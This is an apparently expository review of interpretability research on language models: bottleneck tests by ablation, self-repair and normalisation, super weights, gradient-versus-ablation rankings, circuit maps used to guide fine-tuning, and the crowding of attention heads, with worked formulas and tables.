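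Part of the gap comes from the unit being counted. An ablation in Qwen2.5 acts on a shared set of keys and values, so it disables every head that uses them. In the 1.5B model, one ablation can disable six heads, and six ablations as many as 36. Counted in heads, Qwen's induction circuit could be as spread out as Pythia's, which has 22. On shared facts, the gap would still be wide, at 50 heads against 6.

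The families differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes as well as the type of attention, as Venkatesh acknowledges. For the facts, Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete but asked Qwen2.5 questions. The "shared" facts were not the same for both families, with 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. Isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require training two otherwise identical models, one with them and one without.

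The paper also contradicts itself about the smallest Qwen model. Its table and one sentence of its text put the number of ablations needed for 80% damage on facts at one, but another sentence puts it at eight. The difference matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which factual recall collapses into a single bottleneck. If the correct number is one, the number of heads needed stayed the same and only their location changed, from layer 4 in the smallest model to layer 0 in the larger two.

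In the 1.5B model, ablation at layer 0 reduced accuracy on facts by 97.2%. The text attributes this drop to a single shared set of keys and values, but according to the table's caption, Venkatesh ablated all the heads in the layer. Either way, we can't tell from the drop alone whether the ablation removed factual recall in particular or damaged the model generally.

By Oskin's measure, Qwen2.5 isn't especially concentrated. In the 1.5B model, 132 components make up 90% of the net sum, compared with 81 in GPT-2, where every head has its own keys and values. The two findings are compatible because Oskin counts only direct contributions, which can be tiny for a layer-0 head that every later layer depends on. Oskin left Pythia out of the comparison because its attention and MLP blocks work in parallel, which the method doesn't handle.

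Oskin ran a more controlled test of a different design choice, the nonlinear function in the MLP neurons. With the same data and overall size, replacing GELU with one of three other functions lowered the median count from 53 to between 26 and 36. When traced back through all the layers, the sets shrank from 736 components to between 99 and 182. Oskin attributes both drops to the function alone, but the new models also squashed the value vectors of their attention heads. This is still stronger evidence that architecture affects concentration than a comparison of two separately developed families.

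### Two heads for comparing numbers

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for components of GPT-2 Small that serve a single task and components that serve many. For each of 100 examples per task, they wrote five paraphrases and averaged the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract what these gradients had in common. A component scores highly if it makes up a large part of these directions and the gradients in its layer agree from one example to the next. The method needs no contrasting prompts, so it avoids one source of arbitrariness in activation patching.

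Two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, stood out for comparing numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the date-range task described earlier and on a version with prices. When they restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with the two heads, the logit difference in favour of right answers rose by 0.32 for dates and 0.40 for prices. Random sets of the same size rarely had such an effect.

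Nine other components, which helped with all twelve tasks in the study, together raised the logit difference by 0.99 and 0.86. The two heads therefore account for most of the effect specific to comparing numbers, but their total contribution to the same answers is smaller than that of the nine general-purpose components. On average, each of the two heads contributes 0.16 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for each general-purpose component.

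The two heads may be less specific than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write that the heads had no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but their table lists statistically significant effects on four of them. On the "Mary and John" sentences, the logit difference fell by 0.50, more than it rose on either number task.

### Induction heads in a single layer

DeepSeek's large models take sharing further with multi-head latent attention. Each layer compresses a token's vector into a shorter one, from which all the heads compute their values and most of their keys. The layer computes the rest of each key, which encodes position, separately. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model of this type with 114 million parameters, a residual stream 512 numbers wide and a compressed vector of 128 numbers.

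S and colleagues classified all 192 heads by where they attended. The five they identified as induction heads were all in layer 12, whereas earlier work on standard attention had found such heads in several layers. Induction is therefore completely concentrated when measured by layer, but the five heads may still share the work evenly. S and colleagues suspect that the heads are in one layer because they all depend on the same compressed vector.

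There are several reasons for doubt. S and colleagues trained only one model of this type and no comparable one with standard attention, so the pattern could be an accident of a single run. The five heads directed only 19% to 25% of their attention to the positions that define an induction head, whereas the clearest previous-token heads directed about 95% of theirs to the preceding token. S and colleagues also didn't ablate the five heads, so we don't know how much the model relies on them to continue repetitions.

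The compression seems to leave some capacity unused. S and colleagues squared the singular values of the compression matrix and counted how many it takes to reach 99% of the total. The average was 59 out of 128, and only 17 for 90%. Oskin's net count was much less sensitive to the threshold, rising by no more than a quarter between 90% and 99%. The singular values also describe only the weights, so they don't show how heavily the model uses each direction on real text.

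Layer 15 used the most directions, 88, and also scored highest in a test meant to measure how much each layer's compressed vector matters. S and colleagues added noise to early tokens, measured how much each layer's compressed vector changed, and multiplied that change by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 12, which contains all the induction heads, scored half as high as layer 15. But within a trial, the drop in probability is the same for every layer, so the test shows which layers' vectors the noise changed most, not which layers caused the worse prediction.

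## When does a high score mark a real bottleneck?

The usual way to check a high attribution score is to ablate the part and see whether the behaviour fails. This check can mislead in either direction. A part can look dispensable because another part can replace it, or it can look like a bottleneck for one behaviour when ablating it breaks everything the model does.

### Parts that can replace each other

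Suppose a model's output is

$$\min(1,\; a + b)$$

and components $a$ and $b$ both have the value 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Gradients miss the two components as well, because the formula is flat wherever $a + b$ is greater than 1. Neither component is a bottleneck, but the pair is.

The first study to map the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small found a similar case. Ablating the name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, caused other heads in later layers to take over the copying. These later heads are called backup name movers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the backups also copy names in some ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. On the original task, they began to copy when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups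 therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually cancel after copying.

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation between whole layers of their 7-billion-parameter model, and called it the Hydra effect. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

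Models can learn this without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and was an earlier guess at the cause. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, though dropout may still contribute in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues offer the untested speculation that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that can work around the damage.

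### Normalisation and erasure

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They measured self-repair as the gap between a head's direct and total effects. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

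One cause is layer normalisation, which isn't a repair mechanism in any ordinary sense. The model divides the final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the divisor drops to $S'$ and everything that remains gets scaled up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

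Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect.

Normalisation hides much of the damage if the researcher measures a single logit, but hardly any if they measure the difference between two, because it scales up both. If the strongest rival token has a logit of 14, the right token originally leads by 1.0. Removing the head cuts that lead to 0.51, compared with 0.50 if the divisor had stayed the same.

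Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but warn that this figure is only a rough guide. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. The effect of normalisation also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

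Another cause is erasure, in which a later part responds to a head by subtracting some of what the head added. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP block often did much of the erasing. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. The neurons involved change with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for its removal on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out, so these few neurons are only part of the explanation.

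Self-repair interferes less with finding the most important heads. If one head matters a hundred times as much as another, losing 70% of its measured effect still leaves it far ahead. The ranking becomes unreliable for heads of moderate importance, especially when some of them are repaired much more than others. Rushing and Nanda mention, without testing it systematically, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, these heads are better candidates for real bottlenecks than the name movers.

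### Repair as a standing opposition

In their preprint, Ahmad and colleagues trace self-repair to an opposition already present in the intact model. An ordinary ablation can't settle this because it compares only two states of the model, so they changed a component's signal gradually.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core. They then set the core to different doses of its normal signal, where a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the two statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or other small unit contributed to the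 right verdict. Between −1 and 1, the results lay close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For example, a neuron with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$ contributes −1 in the intact model, so it works against the right verdict. It contributes 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who saw only the first two values might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the same rule gives all three values.

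Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. The weights alone provide further evidence, since units whose input weights more closely matched the direction in which the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

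However, a straight line with a negative slope isn't enough to show opposition. In the formula $\min(1, a + b)$, if $a$ falls from 1 to 0 while $b$ stays at 1, removing $b$ lowers the output by $1 - a$. This is also a straight line with a negative slope, although $b$ never worked against $a$. The better evidence is that the four neurons featured in the preprint all opposed the right verdict in the intact models. On the "Mary and John" task, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes. But a counterweight is defined by its slope alone, so this result doesn't by itself rule out ordinary redundancy.

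The preprint attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked to normalisation, far below the earlier 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because the lower one measures the difference between the logits for "true" and "false", on which normalisation has little effect. It also comes from swapping in the opposite signal, which doesn't necessarily shrink the final vector. The preprint covers only one kind of question, with single-token answers, and most of the units it tested were chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity.

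Its criticism of standard ablations holds even if its account of self-repair turns out to be too simple. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the core's two values, $\Delta$ the value for the opposite statement minus the normal value, and $v$ the value the researcher inserts. The dose is then

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Its signal on each statement is its distance from the pair's midpoint, 2, and the dose is the multiple of that signal that remains after an intervention. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses and doubles the signal, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Replacing the neuron's value with an average of 2 gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but doses of −3 and +3 for another pair with values of 2.4 and 2.2. Averaging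 ablation results over such prompts therefore combines cases in which the signal was weakened, reversed or amplified.

### When gradients and single ablations disagree

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradients with ablations in models small enough to test every head and MLP block. Each model had four layers and 20 components, and learned either to reverse or to sort short lists of numbers. Ye then tested the models on longer lists. The gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient for some of a component's weights, and the ablation score was the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average output.

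For reversal, the gradient and ablation rankings had an average correlation of 0.72. For sorting it was 0.27, and in one of the ten trained models it was −0.18. Ye calls a component a Gradient Bloat if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a Hidden Hero if it ranked at least six places lower. In the sorting models, Bloats were most common in the second layer and Heroes in the last. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of averages gave a similar correlation, 0.34, so the mismatch doesn't depend on one type of ablation.

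Removing a single Bloat from a sorting model lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye reports this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares the whole group with one average member. A fairer comparison would be with the sum of the individual drops, which would be 6.2 points for two Bloats and 12.4 for four. Joint removal did roughly 3.5 to 7 times that much damage. The effect ranged from 10 points in one model to 73 in another, which lost all its accuracy.

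This makes "Bloat" a misleading name. The gradients gave these components high scores, and the models did depend on them as a group. Ablating them one at a time made them look unimportant. In the sorting models, performance fell 25.4 points when Ye removed the two most extreme Bloats and 13.9 points when Ye removed the two most extreme Heroes. The gradient ranking did fail on reversal, where removing the Heroes lowered performance by 36.4 points and removing the Bloats lowered it by 10.1.

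Ye thinks redundancy explains the high gradients, but redundancy can also reduce gradients to zero, as in the formula with $a$ and $b$. A component's layer may explain more. In the sorting models, gradients in the second layer were 3.3 times as large as in the last, and a ranking across layers reflects this difference regardless of what the components do. Methods such as attribution patching multiply the gradient by the change in an activation, so they don't necessarily have the same errors as a ranking by gradient size alone. The pattern may not carry over to large language models, since Ye's models were tiny and trained on artificial tasks.

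### A few parameters that everything depends on

The opposite mistake is to treat general damage as evidence of a specific bottleneck. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) give an extreme example in *House of Cards*. They found the five neurons in one early MLP block that respond most strongly to the start-of-text marker, then silenced them by setting their incoming weights to zero. For comparison, they kept these five and silenced all the other neurons in the block. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

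| Model | Intact | Five neurons silenced | All others in the block silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0 | 39.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.1 | 38.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 38.1 | 76.4 |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so silencing five neurons removed the models' ability to answer. The weights involved, which Oh and colleagues call massive weights, make up about 0.0005% of the 8-billion-parameter model. Predictions of ordinary text also became much worse, and an instruction-tuned version of that model just repeated the user's prompt. The neurons produce very large activations at the start of the text, which are closely tied to attention sinks.

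By the definition used here, these neurons are a bottleneck for almost every behaviour, so they explain very little about any particular one. If a researcher had tested only geography questions, the same ablation would have seemed to show where the model stores its knowledge of geography.

The comparison by Oh and colleagues shows that the five neurons supply most of what later layers need from that block, at least in the smallest and largest of the three models. It doesn't establish their conclusion that pretraining concentrates on learning the massive weights, because silencing the other neurons in one block leaves the rest of the model untouched.

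Zeroing even a single number in a weight matrix can cause damage on this scale. Earlier researchers called such numbers super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal test. Setting two weights to zero in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Zeroing one weight in Mistral 7B lowered its score on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would score.

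Some tests show less of this damage than others. In OLMo-7B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on the science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can apparently still rank four given answers after losing the ability to predict ordinary text.

Size alone doesn't identify super weights. Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights they found in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. They take this as a sign that not all language models have super weights. But in the models where removal did damage, they used positions that earlier researchers had found by looking for extreme activations, and they didn't apply that method to these five. These models may have super weights that aren't their largest weights.

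### Importance and training

Training only the few weights that matter most can make a model worse. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on the science test with OLMo-1B, which scored 60.7% before training. When they trained between 100 and 8,192 of the positions they had selected as super weights and froze everything else, accuracy fell to about 25%. Adding the neighbouring positions in each matrix didn't help. Training 4,096 random positions in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64.2%. LoRA, a standard method that makes small coordinated changes to whole matrices, reached 68.8% on these matrices.

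The comparison with random positions rules out the explanation that training a few scattered weights always fails, but it comes from a single run. The training that failed used the 100 to 8,192 positions chosen as most important. Only two weights in OLMo-1B had passed the removal test, so nearly all of these positions had not been individually shown to be important or to be super weights.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, propose a different way to find critical parameters. They multiply each weight $\theta_i$ by the gradient of the loss $L$:

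$$\text{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The score is the weight times its gradient, with the sign flipped. It is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero, so it applies the idea of attribution patching to weights. A weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.3 gets a score of 0.6. A weight of 0.01 gets the same score only if its gradient is −60.

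Setting about 1,500 of the top-scoring weights in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to zero brought its results close to zero on most of the code, maths and common-sense tests. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did less damage, which shows that deleting just any 1,500 large or sensitive weights isn't enough to cause the collapse.

The formula is much better at finding fragile weights than at predicting how removing them will change the loss. A negative score means that removing the weight should lower the loss, but Datta and colleagues found that removing the weights with the most negative scores also wrecked the models. The estimate holds for small changes, and setting a weight to zero is a change of 100%. The effect of removing thousands of weights at once can also differ from the sum of their scores.

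The examples of damaged output include both general and more specific failures. A Qwen model given a maths problem about a boy called Greg got stuck repeating "Greg". In another case, a damaged model wrote fluently but divided $20 among three siblings instead of four. The second error looks more like a fault in arithmetic reasoning, but checking this would require removing the same weights and testing the model on unrelated tasks.

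The same question applies to the ablation of layer 0 in Qwen2.5, which nearly eliminated factual recall. It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated the ablation on unrelated tasks. A simple check would be to ablate the same heads and measure perplexity on ordinary text, and accuracy on questions whose answers are in the prompt.

### Which tests a bottleneck should pass

These cases suggest six tests, each of which guards against a different mistake.

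| Test | What the researcher does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removes the part and checks the behaviour | A high score for a part the model can do without |
| Sufficiency | Starts from a run where the behaviour fails and restores only this part | A part that matters but has a replacement |
| Specificity | Repeats the removal on unrelated tasks | General damage |
| Matched random controls | Removes equally many similar parts at random | Damage that any removal of this size would do |
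| Several ablation types | Compares zeros, averages and values from other prompts | Effects of an unnatural replacement value |
| Joint ablation | Removes the part together with its likely replacements | A group that is a bottleneck although no member is |

Passing the necessity test alone is weak evidence of a bottleneck, since the massive weights pass it for every task. Failing it is also weak evidence against one, because another component may compensate. In the formula $\min(1, a + b)$ with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1, removing $a$ alone leaves the output at 1, so $a$ fails the necessity test. Removing both drops the output to 0, and restoring $a$ brings it back to 1, so $a$ passes the sufficiency test. A claim that one head is the bottleneck for a specific behaviour needs evidence of at least necessity and specificity, and it should hold under more than one type of ablation.

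A random control should have the same number of parts as the group being tested, of the same kind, from the same layers, and preferably of similar size. Most weights in a large model are close to zero, so deleting 1,500 random ones may do nothing simply because they are small. Matched controls matter most in joint ablations, because removing enough parts will eventually break any model. Ye's drop of 43.8 points would be easier to interpret next to the drop from random groups with the same number of components.

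Joint ablation is also limited by the number of combinations to test. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers have to guess which heads might replace each other. They can remove the known heads and measure the others again, as Gong and colleagues do when searching for backups. They can also vary the signal gradually, which can show how a later part responds before the original part is fully removed.

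Even the results of all six tests apply only to the model, prompts and size of part that the researcher chose. For example, a head can fail the specificity test because it does two unrelated jobs, while a single direction in its output passes.

### Maps made before training

A component can also pass every test and still be the wrong one to train, because training may move the behaviour elsewhere. Several methods for changing a model first identify the components responsible for a task, then update only those and freeze the rest. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether identifying the components first helps.

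Researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on one task while trying to preserve performance on another, and repeatedly mapped which connections between components mattered. The maps changed considerably, even for tasks the models already did well. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLP blocks. Some of that difference could be noise, because maps made from two samples of the same task also differed more in their attention connections than in their MLP connections.

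To test whether the original map was still a useful guide, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training Mistral 7B on arithmetic. They updated all components, 800 selected using the map, or 800 random ones with the same balance of attention and MLP components. Updating the mapped components worked better than updating everything but no better than updating the random ones, so the benefit seems to have come from updating fewer components. However, arithmetic accuracy didn't rise above its starting level, so the experiment tests how well a model keeps a skill while learning to balance two tasks, more than how it acquires one.

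They also tried to make a model forget either hazardous biology or how to continue repetitions. In the table, "forgotten" is the error rate on the task to be forgotten, and "kept" is accuracy on a general question-answering task. Higher is better for both.

| Components updated | Biology forgotten | Biology test: kept | Repetition forgotten | Repetition test: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
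| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| From the map | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The map did slightly better than random choice for biology and almost no better for repetition. Chen and colleagues attribute this to MLP blocks, which store much of a model's factual knowledge and change less during training. That would explain why earlier work on editing or erasing facts found such maps useful. But the advantage for biology is only about two percentage points on each measure, so these two tasks alone are not enough to support the explanation. Maps that included more components did beat random choice.

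Other results also lack a random control. Datta and colleagues used their scores to pick 75% of a model's layers for a forgetting task, and in most comparisons updating only those layers worked better than updating all of them. They didn't test a random 75%, so part of the improvement may have come from updating fewer layers.

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the whole model, mapped the result, and used the new map to choose which components of the original model to train. On arithmetic, this clearly beat both using the original map and choosing components at random. The method isn't practical, because it requires training the whole model first. But the result suggests that the original map failed because it was out of date, and that a map could be useful if researchers could predict where a behaviour will move.

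## When does an attention head or channel carry too much?

Bottleneck tests can show that a behaviour depends on a part, but not that the part carries too much. A convincing case for overload needs three observations: errors rise as the part carries more, they come from interference between the things it carries, and they fall when a researcher removes some of the load. Rising errors alone are weak evidence, because a task with more items is usually harder for every part of the model.

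### How crowding turns into noise

Suppose each feature is a random direction of length 1 in a space of 64 dimensions, the width of a head's value vector in GPT-2 Small. If 16 features are active, the vector is the sum of their directions. A later component can read one feature by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction. That feature contributes 1 to the result, and each of the other 15 contributes its overlap with that direction, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/64. The noise therefore has a variance of 15/64 and a standard deviation of about 0.48, nearly half the signal.

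If the component treats any reading above 0.5 as "present", it misses about 15% of the active features. The table shows how this share depends on the number of active features and the width of the vector, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Active features | Standard deviation of the noise, 64 dimensions | Missed, 64 dimensions | Missed, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 1% | under 0.001% |
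| 8 | 0.33 | 7% | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 15% | 0.02% |
| 32 | 0.70 | 24% | 0.6% |

The noise depends on how many features are active at once, so a model that can represent thousands of features may still read them all reliably if only a few are active at a time. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so the same 16 features barely interfere with each other there. Crowding is more likely where the vector is narrow, as inside a head, or where many features have to be present at one position, such as the last position of a prompt.

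Assuming that features have random directions is pessimistic. Training can give orthogonal directions to features that often occur together, which removes the interference between them, and a neuron that ignores small inputs can discard some of the remaining interference.

### Heads with several jobs

Most heads in GPT-2 Small seem to do more than one thing. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) split each attention layer's output into features and picked the ten most closely tied to each head. They read texts that activated these features and judged whether the ten shared a theme. They did for only 14 of the 144 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

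The features of one head in layer 10 suggested that it had two unrelated jobs: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and completing the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. In a more direct check, ablating this head raised the loss on both tasks more than ablating any other head in the layer.

The 90% figure is rough. Kissane and colleagues report "at least 90%" in their abstract, but they acknowledge that they may have missed a common theme in some heads. A head's top ten features can also include some that it rarely uses.

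A single function can also be spread over several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this attention superposition. For each attention layer of Pythia 160M and Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a replacement made of thousands of tiny heads, or units, that each write along a single direction. In Pythia, the replacement for a layer of 12 heads has about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at each token. About 25% of the learned units were spread across several of the original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" when a phrase containing that word is repeated, was split almost equally between two induction heads in the same layer.

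Ablating one original head would remove only part of such a unit, along with parts of others. But the 25% figure depends on how the replacement is designed, because a method that allows each unit only one output direction may split what is a single job in the original model.

Like a polysemantic neuron, a head with several functions is overloaded only when more than one is needed at the same position. This should be rare for the digit-copying head, since a copied digit and a piece of a web address are seldom both needed at once.

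Two jobs at the same position can even reinforce each other. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads, which they call mixed heads, attend to both the subject and the relation. From "Colosseum", a mixed head extracts associated words such as "Italy" and "Rome", and from "country" it extracts the names of many countries. If the first contribution adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain", then "Italy" gains 4 while the other two gain 2 each, so the combination favors the right answer.

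A head can also end up with several tasks because the layer has fewer heads than tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies a single attention layer trained to infer several linear relationships from examples in its input. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, individual heads encoded several tasks and the layer still solved them efficiently. This was mild sharing in a very simple model, so the result doesn't show how many tasks a head can handle before errors appear.

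### Why many small heads can hold more than one large one

Interference can also come from what a head has stored in its weights, even if few features are active. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations between items one attention layer can store before it starts attending to the wrong items. In the simplest version, each of $m$ items has exactly one partner, which it must attend to whenever the partner is in the text. Since each item needs only one target, any benefit from additional heads can't come from attending to several places at once.

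If the items' vectors have $d$ dimensions and $d$ is smaller than $m$, the vectors must overlap. The query for one item then contains traces of the queries for all the other items that the head serves. In Adler's construction, a correct match scores about $k$, the width of the head's keys. For a head that serves $B$ items, the main source of noise grows as

$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{k \log m}$$

Keeping this noise safely below the signal requires

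$$k \ge c\,\frac{B^2}{d^2}\,\log m$$

where $c$ is a constant. The required width thus grows with the square of the number of items per head. Take 512 items with 64-dimensional vectors. A single head has to serve all 512, so $B/d$ is 8 and the head needs a key width of $64\,c\log m$. Eight heads that serve 64 items each need only $c\log m$ apiece, or $8\,c\log m$ in total. Splitting the work cuts the total width to an eighth.

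Adler tested the prediction by training single layers on 64 to 512 items. Performance rose sharply over a narrow range of total key widths, and the width needed for near-perfect performance closely followed $(m \log m)/d$. With 512 items in 64 dimensions, a single head failed at every width tested, while several small heads succeeded with a much smaller total key width. In a softmax version of the test, the advantage of multiple heads disappeared for 64 items in 32 dimensions, where there is much less overlap. The advantage persisted in a full transformer layer that used GPT-2's word vectors.

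These results meet the conditions for overload fairly well, since errors rise with the number of relations stored per head and fall when more heads share them. The theory is less general than the eightfold saving suggests. It compares one head with eight heads built the same way, and doesn't rule out a better design for a single head. It also covers only where a head attends, not what information the head moves from there. Applying the theory to a trained language model would require counting the relations stored in each head, and Adler points out that nobody can observe this number directly.

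### A single head under rising load

An attention head's output can also get crowded, because it is a weighted average of value vectors, and averaging preserves any interference in those vectors along with the signal. In the September preprint *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) tests this with a single 64-dimensional attention head.

The head receives 64 items, each carrying one feature. On average, about ten items carry one of 16 relevant features, and the others carry irrelevant ones. The head can't attend only to the relevant items because the keys are random tags unrelated to the items' content. A linear readout of the head's output has to detect which relevant features are present. Wang varies the load by changing how many different features exist, from 64 (one per dimension) to 512 (eight per dimension). At one per dimension, all the features are at right angles, so they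 don't interfere.

The head's error rose rapidly with the load. The error fell when Wang trained and tested the head with the value vectors of all irrelevant items set to zero, which shows that these items caused much of it. A gate that shrinks small value vectors brought the error close to the level reached without irrelevant items, but letting the head put some of its attention on nothing didn't help.

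The head can make this gate useful by learning to project every item onto the 16 relevant directions. At high loads, a relevant item keeps a length of 1 after this projection, while a random irrelevant item keeps a length of about $\sqrt{16/64} = 0.5$. A gate that passes longer vectors and shrinks shorter ones can therefore separate the two, whereas an ordinary head averages both. Wang doesn't report whether the trained head works this way.

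This experiment comes closest to a complete demonstration of overload, because it varies the load, includes a control without interference and removes the source of the noise. But the gate's advantage disappeared when the keys carried information about the items' content. The head could then attend almost entirely to relevant items, and did as well as if the irrelevant ones had been removed. In real heads, the keys usually carry at least some of this information, so the heads may avoid most of the crowding by attending mainly to relevant items.

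Wang also added interference to trained language models by mixing vectors from unrelated texts, at 0.4 times the typical length, into the smallest quarter of each head's value vectors. The loss rose by 0.110 nats in an ordinary 124-million-parameter model, but by only 0.029 in a model with a learned gate on its value vectors and 0.021 in one whose heads had the option of attending to nothing. This last model did better mainly because it attended less to the damaged vectors. In a version that damaged half the vectors, those from other texts raised the loss by 0.48 nats, 15 times as much as random noise of the same size (0.032). The noise calculation with random directions may therefore underestimate the harm done by real features.

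The injected interference shows that models are vulnerable to noise in their value vectors, but it doesn't measure how much noise they normally have. The benefit of filtering in ordinary training gives some indication. In models with 350 million parameters whose heads could already attend to nothing, adding a gate lowered the loss by less than 0.01 from about 3.02. The benefit was close to zero in the smallest models and grew with size, so it could matter more at larger scales. So far, the evidence suggests that crowded value vectors do little harm to these models on average text, although they could still cause failures on unusually demanding inputs.

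### The channel for positions in a list

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) describes the clearest candidate for an overloaded channel in a real language model. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small a text that lists several objects to buy, then lists them again in a different order and stops before the last one. The model has to name the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the model strongly tended to name the last object in the first list, whether or not it was the right one.

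They suspected a mechanism known from the "Mary and John" task. There, inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer a later name mover away from the repeated name. To find how the signal gets from one head to another, Merullo and colleagues started with a score that measures how well the output of one weight matrix matches what another reads:

$$\text{score}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\,\lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

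The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the first head writes only along directions that the second does not read, the product and the score are zero. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful, so the researchers split each inhibition head's output matrix into 64 pieces that each write along a single direction, and scored the pieces separately. In one head, a single piece scored five standard deviations above the average.

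Removing the highest-scoring piece from a head usually weakened the inhibition by 7% to 14%. In a stronger test, swapping the signal along these directions between two prompts that called for different names removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names on average, and reversed the model's choice in 35% of cases. The channel is therefore a bottleneck for this task, although it is only a few dimensions wide in a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

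The signal carries a name's position in the prompt rather than the name itself. Pushing the signal one way along a single direction made the name mover avoid whichever name came first, and pushing it the other way made it avoid whichever came second.

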